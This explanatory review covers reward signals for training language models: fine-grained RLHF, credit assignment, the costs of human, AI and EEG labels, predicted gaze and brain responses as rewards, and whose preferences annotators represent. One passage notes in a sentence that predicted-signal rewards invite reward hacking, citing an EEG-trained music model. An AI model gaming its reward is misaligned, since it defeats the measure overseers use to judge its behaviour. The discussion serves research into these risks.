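In ordinary RLHF, the reward model's score arrives at the last token of the reply, and every earlier token gets zero apart from the penalty for drift. PPO estimates which earlier choices helped by using a value model, a second network that predicts the eventual reward from the text so far. If a long reply contains one false sentence, the final score provides little information about which sentence is false.

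In Fine-Grained RLHF, Wu and colleagues asked workers to mark irrelevant or repetitive passages, false or unverifiable statements, and missing information. Workers seldom agreed on where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a given clause was irrelevant or a given sentence was false. The researchers therefore assessed relevance by clause, factual accuracy by sentence, and completeness over the whole answer.

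They trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. During PPO, each score arrives at the end of the segment it describes:

reward at token t = sum of wₖRₖ for every segment ending at t − β log[π(t)/π₀(t)]

Here Rₖ is the score from reward model k, wₖ is its weight, and the last term is the usual penalty for drift, applied to one token. The paper's example is a two-sentence answer about boiling water. The first sentence wrongly says that water takes longer to boil at high altitude. It gets +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for accuracy, or −0.2 in total. The second correctly says that water boils at a lower temperature there, and gets +0.3 and +0.5, or +0.8 in total. The answer then gets +0.3 for completeness. Ordinary RLHF gives the same answer a single reward of −0.35, which doesn't show that the second sentence was right.

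The main experiment used T5-large, a small model for 2023, to answer questions from supplied passages. Judges preferred the fine-grained model's answers to the ordinary RLHF model's in 30.5% of cases and the reverse in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. The fine-grained model's answers also contained fewer factual errors and less irrelevant or repetitive text. The overall preference for it was modest, but only the ordinary RLHF model had been trained directly on such preferences.

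More specific questions also gave the reward models clearer targets. The completeness model correctly identified the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time, while the ordinary reward model correctly predicted overall preferences 57.2% of the time. Workers took about six minutes per question either to mark errors in one answer for the fine-grained data or to compare four answers for the preference data.

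A model can also give feedback this detailed. In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues used Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector, to score GPT-2's text after every sentence. Each sentence's reward was how much it lowered the toxicity score, so a sentence that raised the score from 0.1 to 0.4 received −0.3. The highest score among four samples fell, on average, from 0.192 before training to 0.130 with one reward per text and 0.081 with one per sentence. A general-purpose judge could also mark individual sentences, but the researchers left that for future work.

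Newer methods often try to get finer-grained rewards from a reward model trained only on whole-answer labels. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2026) replaces each sentence with alternatives and measures how the reward changes. It then divides the original reward among the sentences, using a formula from bargaining theory that keeps any one sentence from receiving nearly all of it. For example, if a reply's reward of 1.2 is split 3:2:1 among three sentences, they receive 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. A small network then divides each sentence's reward among its tokens.

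Chen and colleagues argue that assigning reward to smaller units of text can make training worse, because a noisy judgment of a whole answer provides little information about any one token. In their tests with a nine-billion-parameter model, token-level credit alone made training less stable early on, especially at aggressive settings. Dividing the reward among sentences first made training steadier. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the full method won about 53% of comparisons against ordinary RLHF and lost 36.5%.

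The experiments, which used no human raters, don't settle whether sentences or tokens are the better unit. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, the full method beat the sentence-only version by a wider margin than it beat the token-only version, but when a reward model judged them, the wider margin was over the token-only version.

*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (October 2026) assigns credit to each token in a reply. The credit is the dot product of two changes to the policy's token scores, the one that would raise the reward and the one that the training update would make. It is positive when the two changes broadly agree in direction and negative when they conflict, so the method gives more weight to updates that the reward model predicts will help.

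Fine-Grained RLHF adds information because people mark which sentences are false. The two newer methods only redistribute an existing judgment. If the original reward model scores confident falsehoods too highly, dividing its score among sentences or tokens will apply that bias more precisely without correcting it.

Conversations raise the same problem on a larger scale. RLVER gives a single reward at the end of a chat. Rewarding each turn for its own change in the user's mood would be more specific, but it could penalize the model for asking a painful question that made its next reply useful. The best span to reward depends on how long the benefit takes to appear.

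### What a reaction can change

The same reaction may affect one picture or every later user, depending on what the system does with it. Developers have five main options.

| Change | How long it lasts | Whom it affects | How to undo a wrong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic weight update | Until developers replace the model | Everyone who uses that version | Restore an earlier version, or remove the label and retrain |
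| Online training | Until later updates reverse it | Everyone who shares the weights | Restore a saved copy and lose later learning too |
| Per-user reward model | As long as the system keeps it | One user | Correct or delete the user's data and refit the model |
| Changed prompt | As long as the text stays in the prompt | One user, or everyone if it is a standing instruction | Remove the text |
| Another attempt | The current output | One user | Return to the previous output |

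Periodic updates give developers time to check the labels and test the new model before release. But the reward model can still become stale, and Lee and colleagues note that periodically retraining it on the latest policy's replies takes a lot of time. The effect of a wrong label is also hard to remove after training, because it is spread across the parameters along with the effects of every other label.

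Online training here means updating the weights continually as users react, though researchers also use the term when the policy writes fresh replies and a model scores them, as in direct RLAIF. Continual updates shorten the delay between a reaction and a change in the model, but leave less time to catch mistakes. A misread reaction changes the model's next replies, which then change the reactions it learns from. To trace the fault, developers would need frequent saved copies of the model and a record of which reactions went into each update.

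A per-user reward model avoids imposing one person's taste on everyone. Suppose reply A scores 0.9 for warmth and 0.2 for practical detail, while reply B scores 0.1 and 0.8. A user who weights warmth at 70% and practical detail at 30% would get A, by 0.69 to 0.31, while a user with the opposite weights would get B, by 0.59 to 0.41. The system could use these totals to choose between replies without changing the language model, and resetting a user's preferences would mean resetting the two weights.

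Wu and colleagues tested something close to this by changing the weights of their three reward models. When they cut the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, answers became 46% longer. The share of sentences that passed the automatic factual check rose from 76% to 86%, while the share of clauses that passed the relevance check fell from 64% to 43%. They suggest that different weights could suit users with different needs. But they didn't fit the weights to particular people, and doing so for every individual would be impractical because each setting required its own training run.

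A changed prompt can last for one message, as in NeuroChat, or much longer. It can also affect everyone, as OpenAI's change to GPT-4o's standing instructions did. Removing text from a prompt is simple, but replies the text has already influenced may stay in the conversation, and the model will still read them when it writes the next one.

Of the possible responses to a signal, making another attempt affects the least, and its mistakes should be the easiest to reverse. Zhang and colleagues' published procedure doesn't take full advantage of this. Each new picture replaces the last, so a false "not satisfied" discards a picture the viewer liked. After the final rewrite, the system returns the new picture without checking the viewer's reaction to it. Keeping all the pictures and letting the viewer choose would fix both problems, if the viewer had some way to make the choice.

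### Any source can drive any change

In principle, each feedback source can trigger any of the five changes. Harada and Oseki used EEG to update weights, NeuroChat uses it to change a prompt, and Zhang and colleagues used it to request another attempt. A button press or a judge model could also trigger that attempt. A user's message, "I still feel awful," could change the next prompt today or become training data next month, so the delay depends more on the system's design than on the feedback source.

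A system that responds sooner acts on less evidence. A weight update can average thousands of reactions, so random errors partly cancel, but a system that changes the current reply may have only one. With a decoder that is right 66% of the time, as in the calibration data for factual errors, about one decision in three would be wrong. Waiting for nine readings and following the majority would raise accuracy to about 84%, provided that the errors were independent and all nine readings concerned the same question, such as whether the applicant disliked the tone.

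Collecting nine such readings would take about 34 seconds if she reads four words a second and each 15-word sentence produces one usable reaction. She might have finished the reply by then.

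## What does each source cost, and must every user wear a sensor?

A label from a language model now costs two cents or less, while a label from a person costs from a few cents to more than a dollar. A label decoded from brain activity probably costs even more if people have to visit a laboratory, because someone must fit the sensor and collect explicit ratings to train the decoder. Not every user has to wear a sensor, since developers can record a few people and train a model to predict brain responses to new text or images. But a predicted response depends only on the text or image, so it can't show how a particular user reacted.

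### The price of a label

At 2023 prices, Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. They based the AI figure on GPT-4's rates, although the judge in their experiments was PaLM 2. The judge reads each pair of summaries in both orders, and each reading takes 830 tokens of input and 61 of output:

AI label = 2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 = $0.057

The cost estimate for a human label applies Google Cloud's rate of about $0.11 per 50 words to the 304 words in an average post and its two summaries. The comparison leaves out the costs of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the AI labelling.

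Those prices are now out of date. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowd workers earning £9 an hour labelled TikTok comments for hate speech at $0.083 per comment, while GPT-5.2 did it for about $0.001 per comment. Preference labels should cost more, because comparing two long replies takes longer than classifying a short comment.

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) priced complete training examples, each with a conversation, two replies and a label. The synthetic price covers, at current commercial rates, a small model that writes the conversation and both replies and a larger judge that votes on each pair 32 times. The human price of $1.30 per example is the low end of a range they derived from a 2022 report of at least $60,000 in crowd-worker pay for about 39,000 to 45,000 examples.

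| Study and task | Human | AI | Human price divided by AI price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, summaries (2023 prices) | $0.67 | $0.06 | 11 |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, hate speech | $0.083 | $0.001 | about 75 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, helpful dialogue | $1.30 | $0.0102 | 127 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, summaries | $1.30 | $0.0194 | 67 |

Text cues are cheap to collect because the user has already written the message and the system only has to run a model to interpret it. Training with simulated users costs more because a model must also write the user's side of every conversation.

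Quoted prices can leave out the cost of discarded labels. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers decided whether "they" referred to one person or several, at a nominal $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers had to pay everyone but kept only some workers' answers, so 100 usable labels cost $93.33. Labels from carefully recruited local students fell between those two prices, at $68.75 per 100.

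### What the same budget buys

For helpful dialogue, $100 buys 76 human examples or about 9,800 synthetic ones. Banerjee and colleagues trained three open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on $100 to $1,000 worth of data from either source, and also tested a $13,000 budget for human data alone. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred replies, then used direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

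Synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. Human data did little for helpful dialogue at those budgets. At $13,000, it beat the best synthetic result on helpful dialogue for two of the three models, but on summaries for none of them. Small human datasets could also make a model worse. Before training, a judge model rated Qwen-2.5-7B's summaries above the reference summaries 41% of the time. Training on 230 human examples ($300) lowered that to 20%, and it took about 6,000 examples ($7,800) to recover.

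When Banerjee and colleagues split $13,000 between human and synthetic data, summaries by Llama-3.1-8B had win rates of 52–56%, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for the best synthetic data. They didn't choose which examples people should label, so their result doesn't rule out the gains that other teams got by sending people only the difficult pairs.

The comparison strongly supports using synthetic data on a small budget, but its support for AI labels in particular is weaker. The two kinds of data differ in who wrote the replies as well as who judged them. Because the models first imitate the preferred replies, better-written replies could account for part of the gain. A language model also chose the winners. Two of the paper's authors checked 50 of its choices on each task and agreed with 66–78% of them, about as often as they agreed with each other.

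### How many labels an hour?

Human time is in some ways a better measure of cost than money, because wages vary between countries and years. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) had the fastest labelling here. Three students checked whether models' answers matched known correct ones, and each made 3,600 judgments in about six hours for a $75 gift card. Each judgment therefore took about six seconds and cost about two cents.

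In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) collected ordinary preference labels to compare with brain signals. Three people made 2,000 choices between pairs of two-second driving clips, which took about 10 hours of labelling. In the EEG image study by Zhang and colleagues, each participant completed 130 trials in a session of about an hour and a half. Each trial took roughly 28 seconds, and rest breaks filled some of the remaining time.

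| Task | Labels per hour |
|---|---|
| Checking an answer against the correct one | 600 |
| Choosing between two driving clips | 200 |
| Rating a picture while wearing an EEG cap | 87 |
| Deciding whether "they" is singular or plural | 50–100 |

The tasks differ too much for these rates to rank the feedback sources. A two-second clip takes far less time to judge than two long chatbot replies. Counting only the trials that the researchers kept, at most 100 per person, also lowers the EEG rate to about 67 an hour. The EEG sessions didn't reduce the labelling work either, because participants rated every picture twice by hand.

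Implicit feedback saves labour only if a system records it during something people already do. The job applicant would read the chatbot's reply anyway, so recording her reaction takes no extra reading time. But a volunteer who comes to a laboratory to judge the sentiment of film reviews, as in the recordings that Harada and Oseki used, is doing extra work to provide the feedback.

Even in ordinary use, a decoder has to make up for the time spent calibrating it. If calibration takes an hour and a half, the length of the EEG image session, the same person could have provided 300 explicit labels in that time at 200 choices an hour. If the decoder is 80.7% accurate and its errors are random, it needs about 2.7 labels to match one error-free label, so it would have to collect about 800 reactions to match those 300 labels. At 66% accuracy, it would need more than 2,900.

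### What a cheaper headset loses

For *Alljoined-1.6M*, Xu, Bruzadin Nunes and colleagues (2025) recorded EEG from 20 people with a 32-channel Emotiv headset that cost about $2,200, including sensors and software. They estimate that the 64-channel research system used for an earlier dataset, THINGS-EEG2, cost about $60,000, or 27 times as much. Most of the authors work for the company Alljoined.

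Participants watched photographs of objects flash past at five a second. Software then tried to use the EEG to find the right photograph among the test images, or to reconstruct it. Human raters also tried to identify the photographs from the reconstructions. The table compares the results of three existing methods on the two datasets.

| Method | Right photograph ranked first, research equipment | Same, cheaper headset | Human identification, research equipment | Same, cheaper headset |
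|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENIGMA | 27.6% | 6.0% | 83.1% | 65.4% |
| ATM-S | 30.2% | 0.5% | 77.1% | 60.3% |
| Perceptogram | – | – | 79.2% | 62.0% |

With 200 test photographs, random guessing would rank the right one first 0.5% of the time. ENIGMA still performed above chance on the cheaper recordings, but ATM-S did not. Different people took part in the two experiments, so the equipment may not explain the whole loss in accuracy. The smaller number of channels explains little of it, since the gains from adding channels began to shrink after 24.

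More data partly compensated for the noise. ENIGMA improved steadily as Xu and colleagues gave it more recordings, with no sign of levelling off, though less efficiently than on the research-grade data. But the test scores come from recordings averaged over 80 viewings of each photograph, which a feedback system couldn't collect.

With a cheap headset, the main expense is people's time. Xu and colleagues allow $50 an hour for participants and technicians. At that rate, twenty people attending four two-hour sessions would cost $8,000, nearly four times the price of the headset. At 87 trials an hour, each decoded label costs roughly $0.57 before equipment. Because decoding is 80.7% accurate, matching one error-free label takes about $1.53 worth of trials. Laboratory EEG would cost about as much as the human examples in Banerjee and colleagues' estimate, and far more than synthetic ones.

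### Gel, movement and calibration

The cheaper headset still used gel electrodes. Someone has to put conductive gel between each electrode and the scalp, check the contact and help clean up afterwards. Dry electrodes are more convenient but generally produce a noisier signal.

Movement adds more noise. Xu and colleagues recorded people sitting in a dark, quiet room, 60 centimetres from a screen. Zhuang and colleagues recorded people turning a steering wheel and pressing pedals, so they had to clean the recordings in several stages. They also discarded trials in which eye tracking showed the driver wasn't watching the car ahead. Someone reading replies on a phone during a commute would probably move more than either group.

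Researchers also exclude some participants entirely. Xu and colleagues chose 20 of 48 people for their good performance and engagement. Zhuang and colleagues kept 20 of 32, excluding those who felt sick in the virtual-reality headset or did not engage enough with the driving. These exclusions raise the cost of each usable recording, just as rejecting crowd workers raises the cost of each usable label.

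A decoder has to work for the person wearing the sensor. Santaniello and colleagues needed about a fifth of each new person's data before their fNIRS decoders beat guessing. One calibration may not be enough, because electrodes end up in slightly different places each time and a person's alertness changes.

Pretrained EEG models may reduce this work. They learn general features of brain activity from large collections of recordings, then adapt to a particular task. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the pretrained model LaBraM reached 80.7% accuracy, compared with 70.2% for EEGNet, a neural network with no pretraining. But LaBraM was only about three points more accurate than a support vector machine, a much older and simpler type of classifier, which reached 77.9% with hand-designed features. The experiment doesn't measure how much calibration time pretraining saves, since LaBraM still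 learned from the participants' explicit ratings.

### Recording a few people on behalf of everyone else

Developers can use recordings from a small group to update a language model's weights, and then anyone can use the model without a sensor. Harada and Oseki's version of GPT-2 already works this way. Developers can also train a predictor to estimate people's responses from the text or image alone, and use its estimates as rewards.

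Furman, Kay and Kogan (2026), who are affiliated with a company, propose a system of the first kind called Reinforcement Learning from Brain Feedback. It would convert a listener's decoded EEG into a continuous reward for a language model. They describe conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard framework for an agent that can't directly observe everything it needs to know. Here, the hidden part is the listener's mental state.

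Training would begin with supervised fine-tuning, then calibrate models that predict cognitive states, and end with reinforcement learning. The reward would combine prediction accuracy, "cognitive resonance", and the application's goals. The proposal also describes a prototype platform, Isaac, and a protocol for testing the idea.

The proposal hypothesizes that a model trained on EEG rewards would keep its communication skills when EEG is no longer available, and that conversations with sensor wearers would produce data for better decoders. Changes to the model's weights would persist after the user removed the headset, but the proposal doesn't yet establish that such a noisy reward can teach useful skills in the first place.

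### Predicted gaze in a reward model

Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, added gaze information to a reward model without an eye tracker. Two existing networks, trained on recordings of people reading English text, predicted how readers would look at each token of a prompt and reply. One predicted total reading time, and the other predicted five measures, including how long a reader would first pause on a word and what share of readers would look at it.

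Another network converted these predictions into vectors, which the researchers either placed before the text vectors or added to them. The reward models then learned from ordinary human preference labels with the Bradley–Terry loss. The training pairs came from two datasets, about 6,600 from OASST1 and 5,900 from HelpSteer2. The table shows how often each reward model scored the preferred reply higher, using the best gaze version in each case.

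| Starting model | OASST1, text only | OASST1, with gaze | HelpSteer2, text only | HelpSteer2, with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 70.2% | 54.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 71.5% | 53.3% | 62.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 54.1% | 58.7% |

The gains range from about four to nine percentage points. The "over 10%" in the paper's introduction is a relative improvement. These gains are for the best gaze version, so they slightly overstate the method's benefit, but every gaze version beat the text-only model on both datasets.

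However, the text-only models were only a little better than guessing on HelpSteer2, and they scored between 41% and 51% on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The best gaze version reached 60.5%. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues attribute the low baseline scores partly to small models and small training sets. A stronger reward model might gain less from gaze, just as real EEG did not improve on pretrained reward models in *VLFEEDBACK-EEG*. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues did not test whether the more accurate rewards produce a better language model, and left that to future work.

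### Predicted brain responses in a driving simulator

Zhuang and colleagues predicted brain responses from images of the road. Participants wore a 64-channel EEG cap and drove in virtual reality behind a car that braked without warning. The researchers looked for the P3, a rise in voltage about 300 to 500 milliseconds after an unexpected event. They split the trials evenly into strong and weak responses, then trained a small network to predict a trial's group from a sequence of images.

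The network was right 82% of the time. In recordings it had not seen during training, the trials it classed as strong showed a clear P3 on average. But according to the supplement to *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, the researchers split the recordings at random rather than by person, so the test doesn't show that the predictions hold for new drivers.

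A simulated car then learned to drive by reinforcement learning, with nobody wearing a cap. If p is the predicted probability of a strong brain response, its reward at each moment was

reward = −p + rewards and penalties for following distance, stopping and collisions

The car therefore lost up to one point for a situation likely to provoke a strong response and 100 points for a collision. For comparison, Zhuang and colleagues trained another car with a reward model based on the 2,000 human choices between clips. The driving score combines the distance completed with a penalty for collisions and has a maximum of 100. The table gives the average and spread for models trained from five random starting points.

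| Training method | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| With human preferences | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| With predicted brain responses | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

Predicted brain responses greatly improved braking compared with standard training. Their 13-point lead over human preferences could easily be due to chance. If the spreads are standard deviations, the lead has a standard error of about 22 points.

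The brain recordings did not clearly save human time compared with the preference labels, which took about 10 hours altogether. Each participant completed four braking sessions of about six minutes, or about eight hours in total for the 20 people in the final analysis. That total leaves out cap fitting, rest breaks and the 12 people whose data the researchers excluded.

It's also unclear what the predicted response represents. The P3 was larger when participants had to brake than when an AI system braked for them, so it may reflect mental effort or preparation to act as well as danger. A useful control would replace the predicted response with a penalty for a short time to collision, which the simulator can calculate directly. If the car drove just as well, the brain data would have added little beyond a hazard warning. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two driving scenarios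 and that their predictor is specific to the scenario.

### What can a predicted signal add?

A signal calculated from the text contains no extra information about the person reading it. Suppose software uses only the prompt x and replies A and B to calculate predicted signals s_A and s_B. Then

P(A preferred to B | x, A, B, s_A, s_B) = P(A preferred to B | x, A, B)

Predicted signals would add nothing for anyone who could extract everything relevant from the text. A real recording can add information because two people can react differently to the same words. If a sentence of sympathy comforts one job applicant and irritates another, their recordings may differ, but the predictor will give the same output for both. Developers could give the predictor information about each person, but they would have to collect it.

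Actual reward models don't extract everything from the text, so a predictor can still help. It may pass on patterns from earlier recordings, such as which passages slow people down, and it can estimate a typical response without the random noise in any single recording. But the gains could also have less interesting explanations. The gaze-based reward models had slightly more parameters than the text-only ones, and reading time depends partly on word length and frequency, which software can count. Feeding the models these counts, or gaze predicted from the wrong text, would help separate the explanations.

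In a later proposal, *Improving Vision-LLMs with Human Cognitive Signals*, Lopez Cardona, Abadal and Arapakis plan to record real gaze while people label preferences and to compare it with synthetic gaze. This would test how much information is lost by predicting gaze instead of measuring it with a sensor.

Developers can also extend ordinary preference labels to new examples without any sensor. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations, on a few human labels and then used it to label other examples. The paper compared a policy trained on the probe's labels with one trained on 50,000 original labels, a hundred times as many as the probe had needed. In a small human evaluation, the policy trained on the probe's labels won 76.2% of comparisons when both policies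 used IPO, a relative of DPO. DPO was more sensitive to errors in the probe's labels.

One percent of 50,000 labels is 500, which would take only two and a half hours to collect at the pace of the driving study. A fair test of a predicted brain signal would therefore spend as many human hours on explicit labels as on recordings, and extend both to the same new examples.

Using a predictor as a reward also makes reward hacking possible, as the music model that Neupane and colleagues trained on EEG showed. Like a reward model, a predictor can become outdated as the policy changes, and developers would then have to record people's responses to the new outputs to check whether its predictions still hold.

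## Whose reactions are recorded, and with what consent?

Different feedback sources draw on different people, and researchers often haven't recorded the people they hope to serve. In RLHF, the judgments come from annotators hired by a company. In RLAIF, they come from the people who wrote the judge's principles and, less visibly, from those whose writing and labels trained the judge model. Text cues come from users who put their feelings into words, although most experiments simulate those users. Brain signals come only from people who can wear the sensor, sit through calibration and produce a signal that the decoder can read.

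### Do different groups prefer different answers?

Different groups prefer somewhat different answers, but people within each group also disagree widely. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models about subjects of their choice. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without guidelines on what makes an answer good.

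The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Palm 2 ranked four places lower among people in the US than it did overall, Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, so some of this variation is noise. Groups also raised different subjects, which can affect ratings. But people who asked essentially the same question, such as whether God exists, still preferred different answers.

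The researchers then simulated panels that each chose one model for everybody. Panels drawn from a single group tended to choose models that suited people outside that group less well. In the US data, models chosen by panels of 100 white people suited the population better on average than those chosen by representative panels, but suited people who weren't white less well. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of giving the answer a participant liked best among those on screen. PRISM still overrepresents white, Western and educated people, and all its participants spoke English.

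In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) kept the topic constant by using only replies to one set of prompts about gender. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany, who each rated five replies on five qualities.

| Raters | Compared with | How they rated the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | 18% less toxic, 20.9% less stereotyped |
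| Conservatives | Liberals | 27.9% more sensitive, 27% more emotionally aware |
| Black participants | White participants | 58% more sensitive, 44% more emotionally aware |
| People aged 51–60 | People aged 18–30 | 40.6% less helpful |

The percentages come from a statistical model of five-point ratings and probably describe differences in odds, not in average scores. Agreement about toxicity within groups was low. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants.

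Ali and colleagues also fine-tuned seven language models on ratings from different groups. On emotional awareness, training on liberals' ratings gave results 5.0 percentage points better than training on conservatives' ratings, and training on white participants' ratings gave results 4.7 points better than training on Black participants' ratings. On toxicity, training on women's ratings gave results 3.4 points better than training on men's. In all three comparisons, the better result came from the group that had judged the replies more harshly. Strict ratings may be more useful for removing faults, so these results don't show that one group has better judgment.

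Demographics explain only a small part of most individual judgments. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) analysed people's labels of tweets as sexist or not. Characteristics such as gender, age and ethnicity accounted for about 8% of the variance in the labels, and the content of the tweet mattered far more.

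Two groups can have opposite majorities even when group membership explains little of the variance in their choices. Suppose 60% of one group prefer the sympathetic reply to the job applicant, 60% of another prefer the CV tips, and the groups are the same size. The variance of all the choices is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The variance between the groups is 0.1², or 0.01, so membership explains only 4% of the total. Someone's group would be a poor predictor of her choice, but a company that hired from only one group would still train its model towards the reply that most of the other group like less.

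### Choosing the annotators and the answers they see

One remedy is to select annotators as some governments select citizens' assemblies. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used a lottery to draw a panel of 145 people from PRISM, with quotas that matched US adults on seven characteristics. They trained one set of models only on the panel's preferences. For another set, they kept every participant's data but weighted each person's average loss, L, by that person's chance of selection, π:

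loss = Σ πᵢLᵢ / Σ πᵢ

Someone with a 30% chance of selection counts three times as much as someone with a 10% chance, regardless of how many answers each rated. Sana and colleagues compared the trained Llama models against 75 principles that a representative US panel had chosen. The models trained on the 145-person panel's data consistently ranked first, and the weighted version consistently beat ordinary training on everyone's data.

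The quotas apply to one characteristic at a time, so a panel could contain the right number of women and of older people but hardly any older women. Some panel members also lived outside the US. The match with American opinion is therefore only approximate, though it improved the results.

Whether a panel of annotators should mirror the population depends on its members' role, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) explains. If annotators stand in for a company's designers, the company has reason to hire people who think like them. If annotators have the authority to decide how a model should behave, fairness requires a representative panel. A small minority might even need more places than its share of the population would give it, so that it has some influence.

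Even a representative panel can only choose among the answers it is shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples designed to be nationally representative. Participants chose between answers that expressed different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. When the researchers gave the same prompts in English to 21 language models, the models' answers matched the values of only 41% of participants.

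This is a problem for preference data because the candidate answers usually come from such models. Sets of four answers included one with traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, the dataset in which the preference for agreeable replies was weakest. They also found that standard training methods could not teach a model these differences in values from PRISM's original answers, even though PRISM's participants were varied.

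Training a separate version for each person, which might avoid the problem of choosing a panel, has so far added little. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM participants back after two years to talk with four models, without telling them which was which. A model trained on everyone's ratings scored 4.3 points higher out of 100 than the starting model. One that had also learned from the individual participant's earlier ratings scored only 1.5 points more. Much of the benefit came from training on feedback in general, partly because it led to longer answers, which participants liked.

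### Whose views does a judge model pass on?

Developers have to test a judge model on the task to know whose views it will reproduce. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models' content-moderation decisions with those of human annotators. On one dataset, a small Llama model was closest to men aged 30–50 from the Indian cultural sphere, while a small Qwen model was closer to men aged 18–30 from Arab cultures. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that different models usually agreed with the same demographic group within a dataset, but which group that was depended on the dataset. The results differ on how much the choice of model matters, but neither shows that a judge model always agrees with the same group.

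Telling a model to judge as a member of a group isn't a reliable remedy. Mohammadi and colleagues gave models descriptions that combined gender, age, ethnicity, education and region, but this often failed to improve their agreement with human labels. Richer descriptions didn't solve the problem in *PRISM-X*, where GPT-4o played each participant using the person's demographics and written account of their values. It held its own conversations with the four models and ranked them. Its top choice matched the real participant's 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time.

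The simulator nevertheless ranked the four models in the same overall order as people did, so a simulated population can be right on average while misrepresenting most of its members.

### People who cannot easily speak or type

Brain signals could be most useful to people who have clear preferences but little control over their speech or movement, such as people with ALS, which progressively destroys the nerve cells that control movement. Zhang and colleagues intended their EEG interface for these users but tested it only on healthy young adults, so the study provides no direct evidence that it works for patients.

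The paper describes the device's yes-or-no output as a high-reliability way for people with severe impairments to confirm a choice. Its best decoder was right about 81% of the time, so it would get almost one answer in five wrong. That might be tolerable for choosing pictures but would be a serious limitation for someone using the device to consent to treatment.

The EEG decoder should be compared with the aids these users already have. Many people with ALS can still control their eyes after losing the use of their hands and voice, and can type by looking at letters on a screen. An eye-controlled system can also show "yes" and "no" buttons. It lets users choose deliberately and, unlike the EEG decoder, explain what they want changed.

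A yes-or-no signal that is right 80.7% of the time carries about 0.29 bits of information, while a correct choice among 26 equally likely letters carries 4.7 bits, about sixteen times as much. But real letters are more predictable, and eye typing can be slow and tiring, so these figures don't show which system patients would prefer. To find out, researchers would have to give the same patients both systems and compare speed, errors and fatigue.

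EEG would have a stronger advantage for someone who could no longer use an eye tracker. But if the interface involved looking at pictures, they would still need vision and some control over their gaze. Researchers have tested other brain–computer interfaces with people who have ALS, including spelling systems and implanted decoders of attempted speech. Those systems detect what the user is deliberately trying to communicate. Their success is evidence that brain signals can help patients, but it doesn't show that a passive decoder can read a patient's satisfaction.

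### Autistic and other neurodivergent users

Autistic people and people with ADHD or dyslexia may want different answers from those that most annotators reward. The evidence concerns preferences for text and doesn't justify assuming that these users feel less or express themselves badly. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (Gupta and Buryi, 2026) reviews studies in which users found chatbots' default answers too indirect or dense. In one study, autistic workers who wanted help with communication preferred a model's replies over messages written by people, because the model gave steps and kept a neutral tone. Clinicians in that study worried that relying on such help could increase the pressure to conform.

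Gupta and Buryi tested whether a chatbot adapts when its prompt describes a neurodivergent user. They gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 four invented profiles and 24 questions, including some that asked how to seem more "normal". Judge models scored each answer from 0 to 4 on how much it encouraged masking. Masking means hiding neurodivergent traits to fit in, and it may harm a person's mental health.

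| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Neurodivergent profile only | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Profile and instructions on how to adapt | 0.31 | 0.50 |

Stating that the user was neurodivergent made almost no difference to the models' advice to mask, although their answers contained fewer softening words such as "perhaps". The models gave noticeably less of this advice only when the prompt told them not to give it. Identifying a user's group is therefore a poor substitute for knowing what she wants. The profiles didn't describe real people, however, so the experiment can't show whether anyone found the new answers better.

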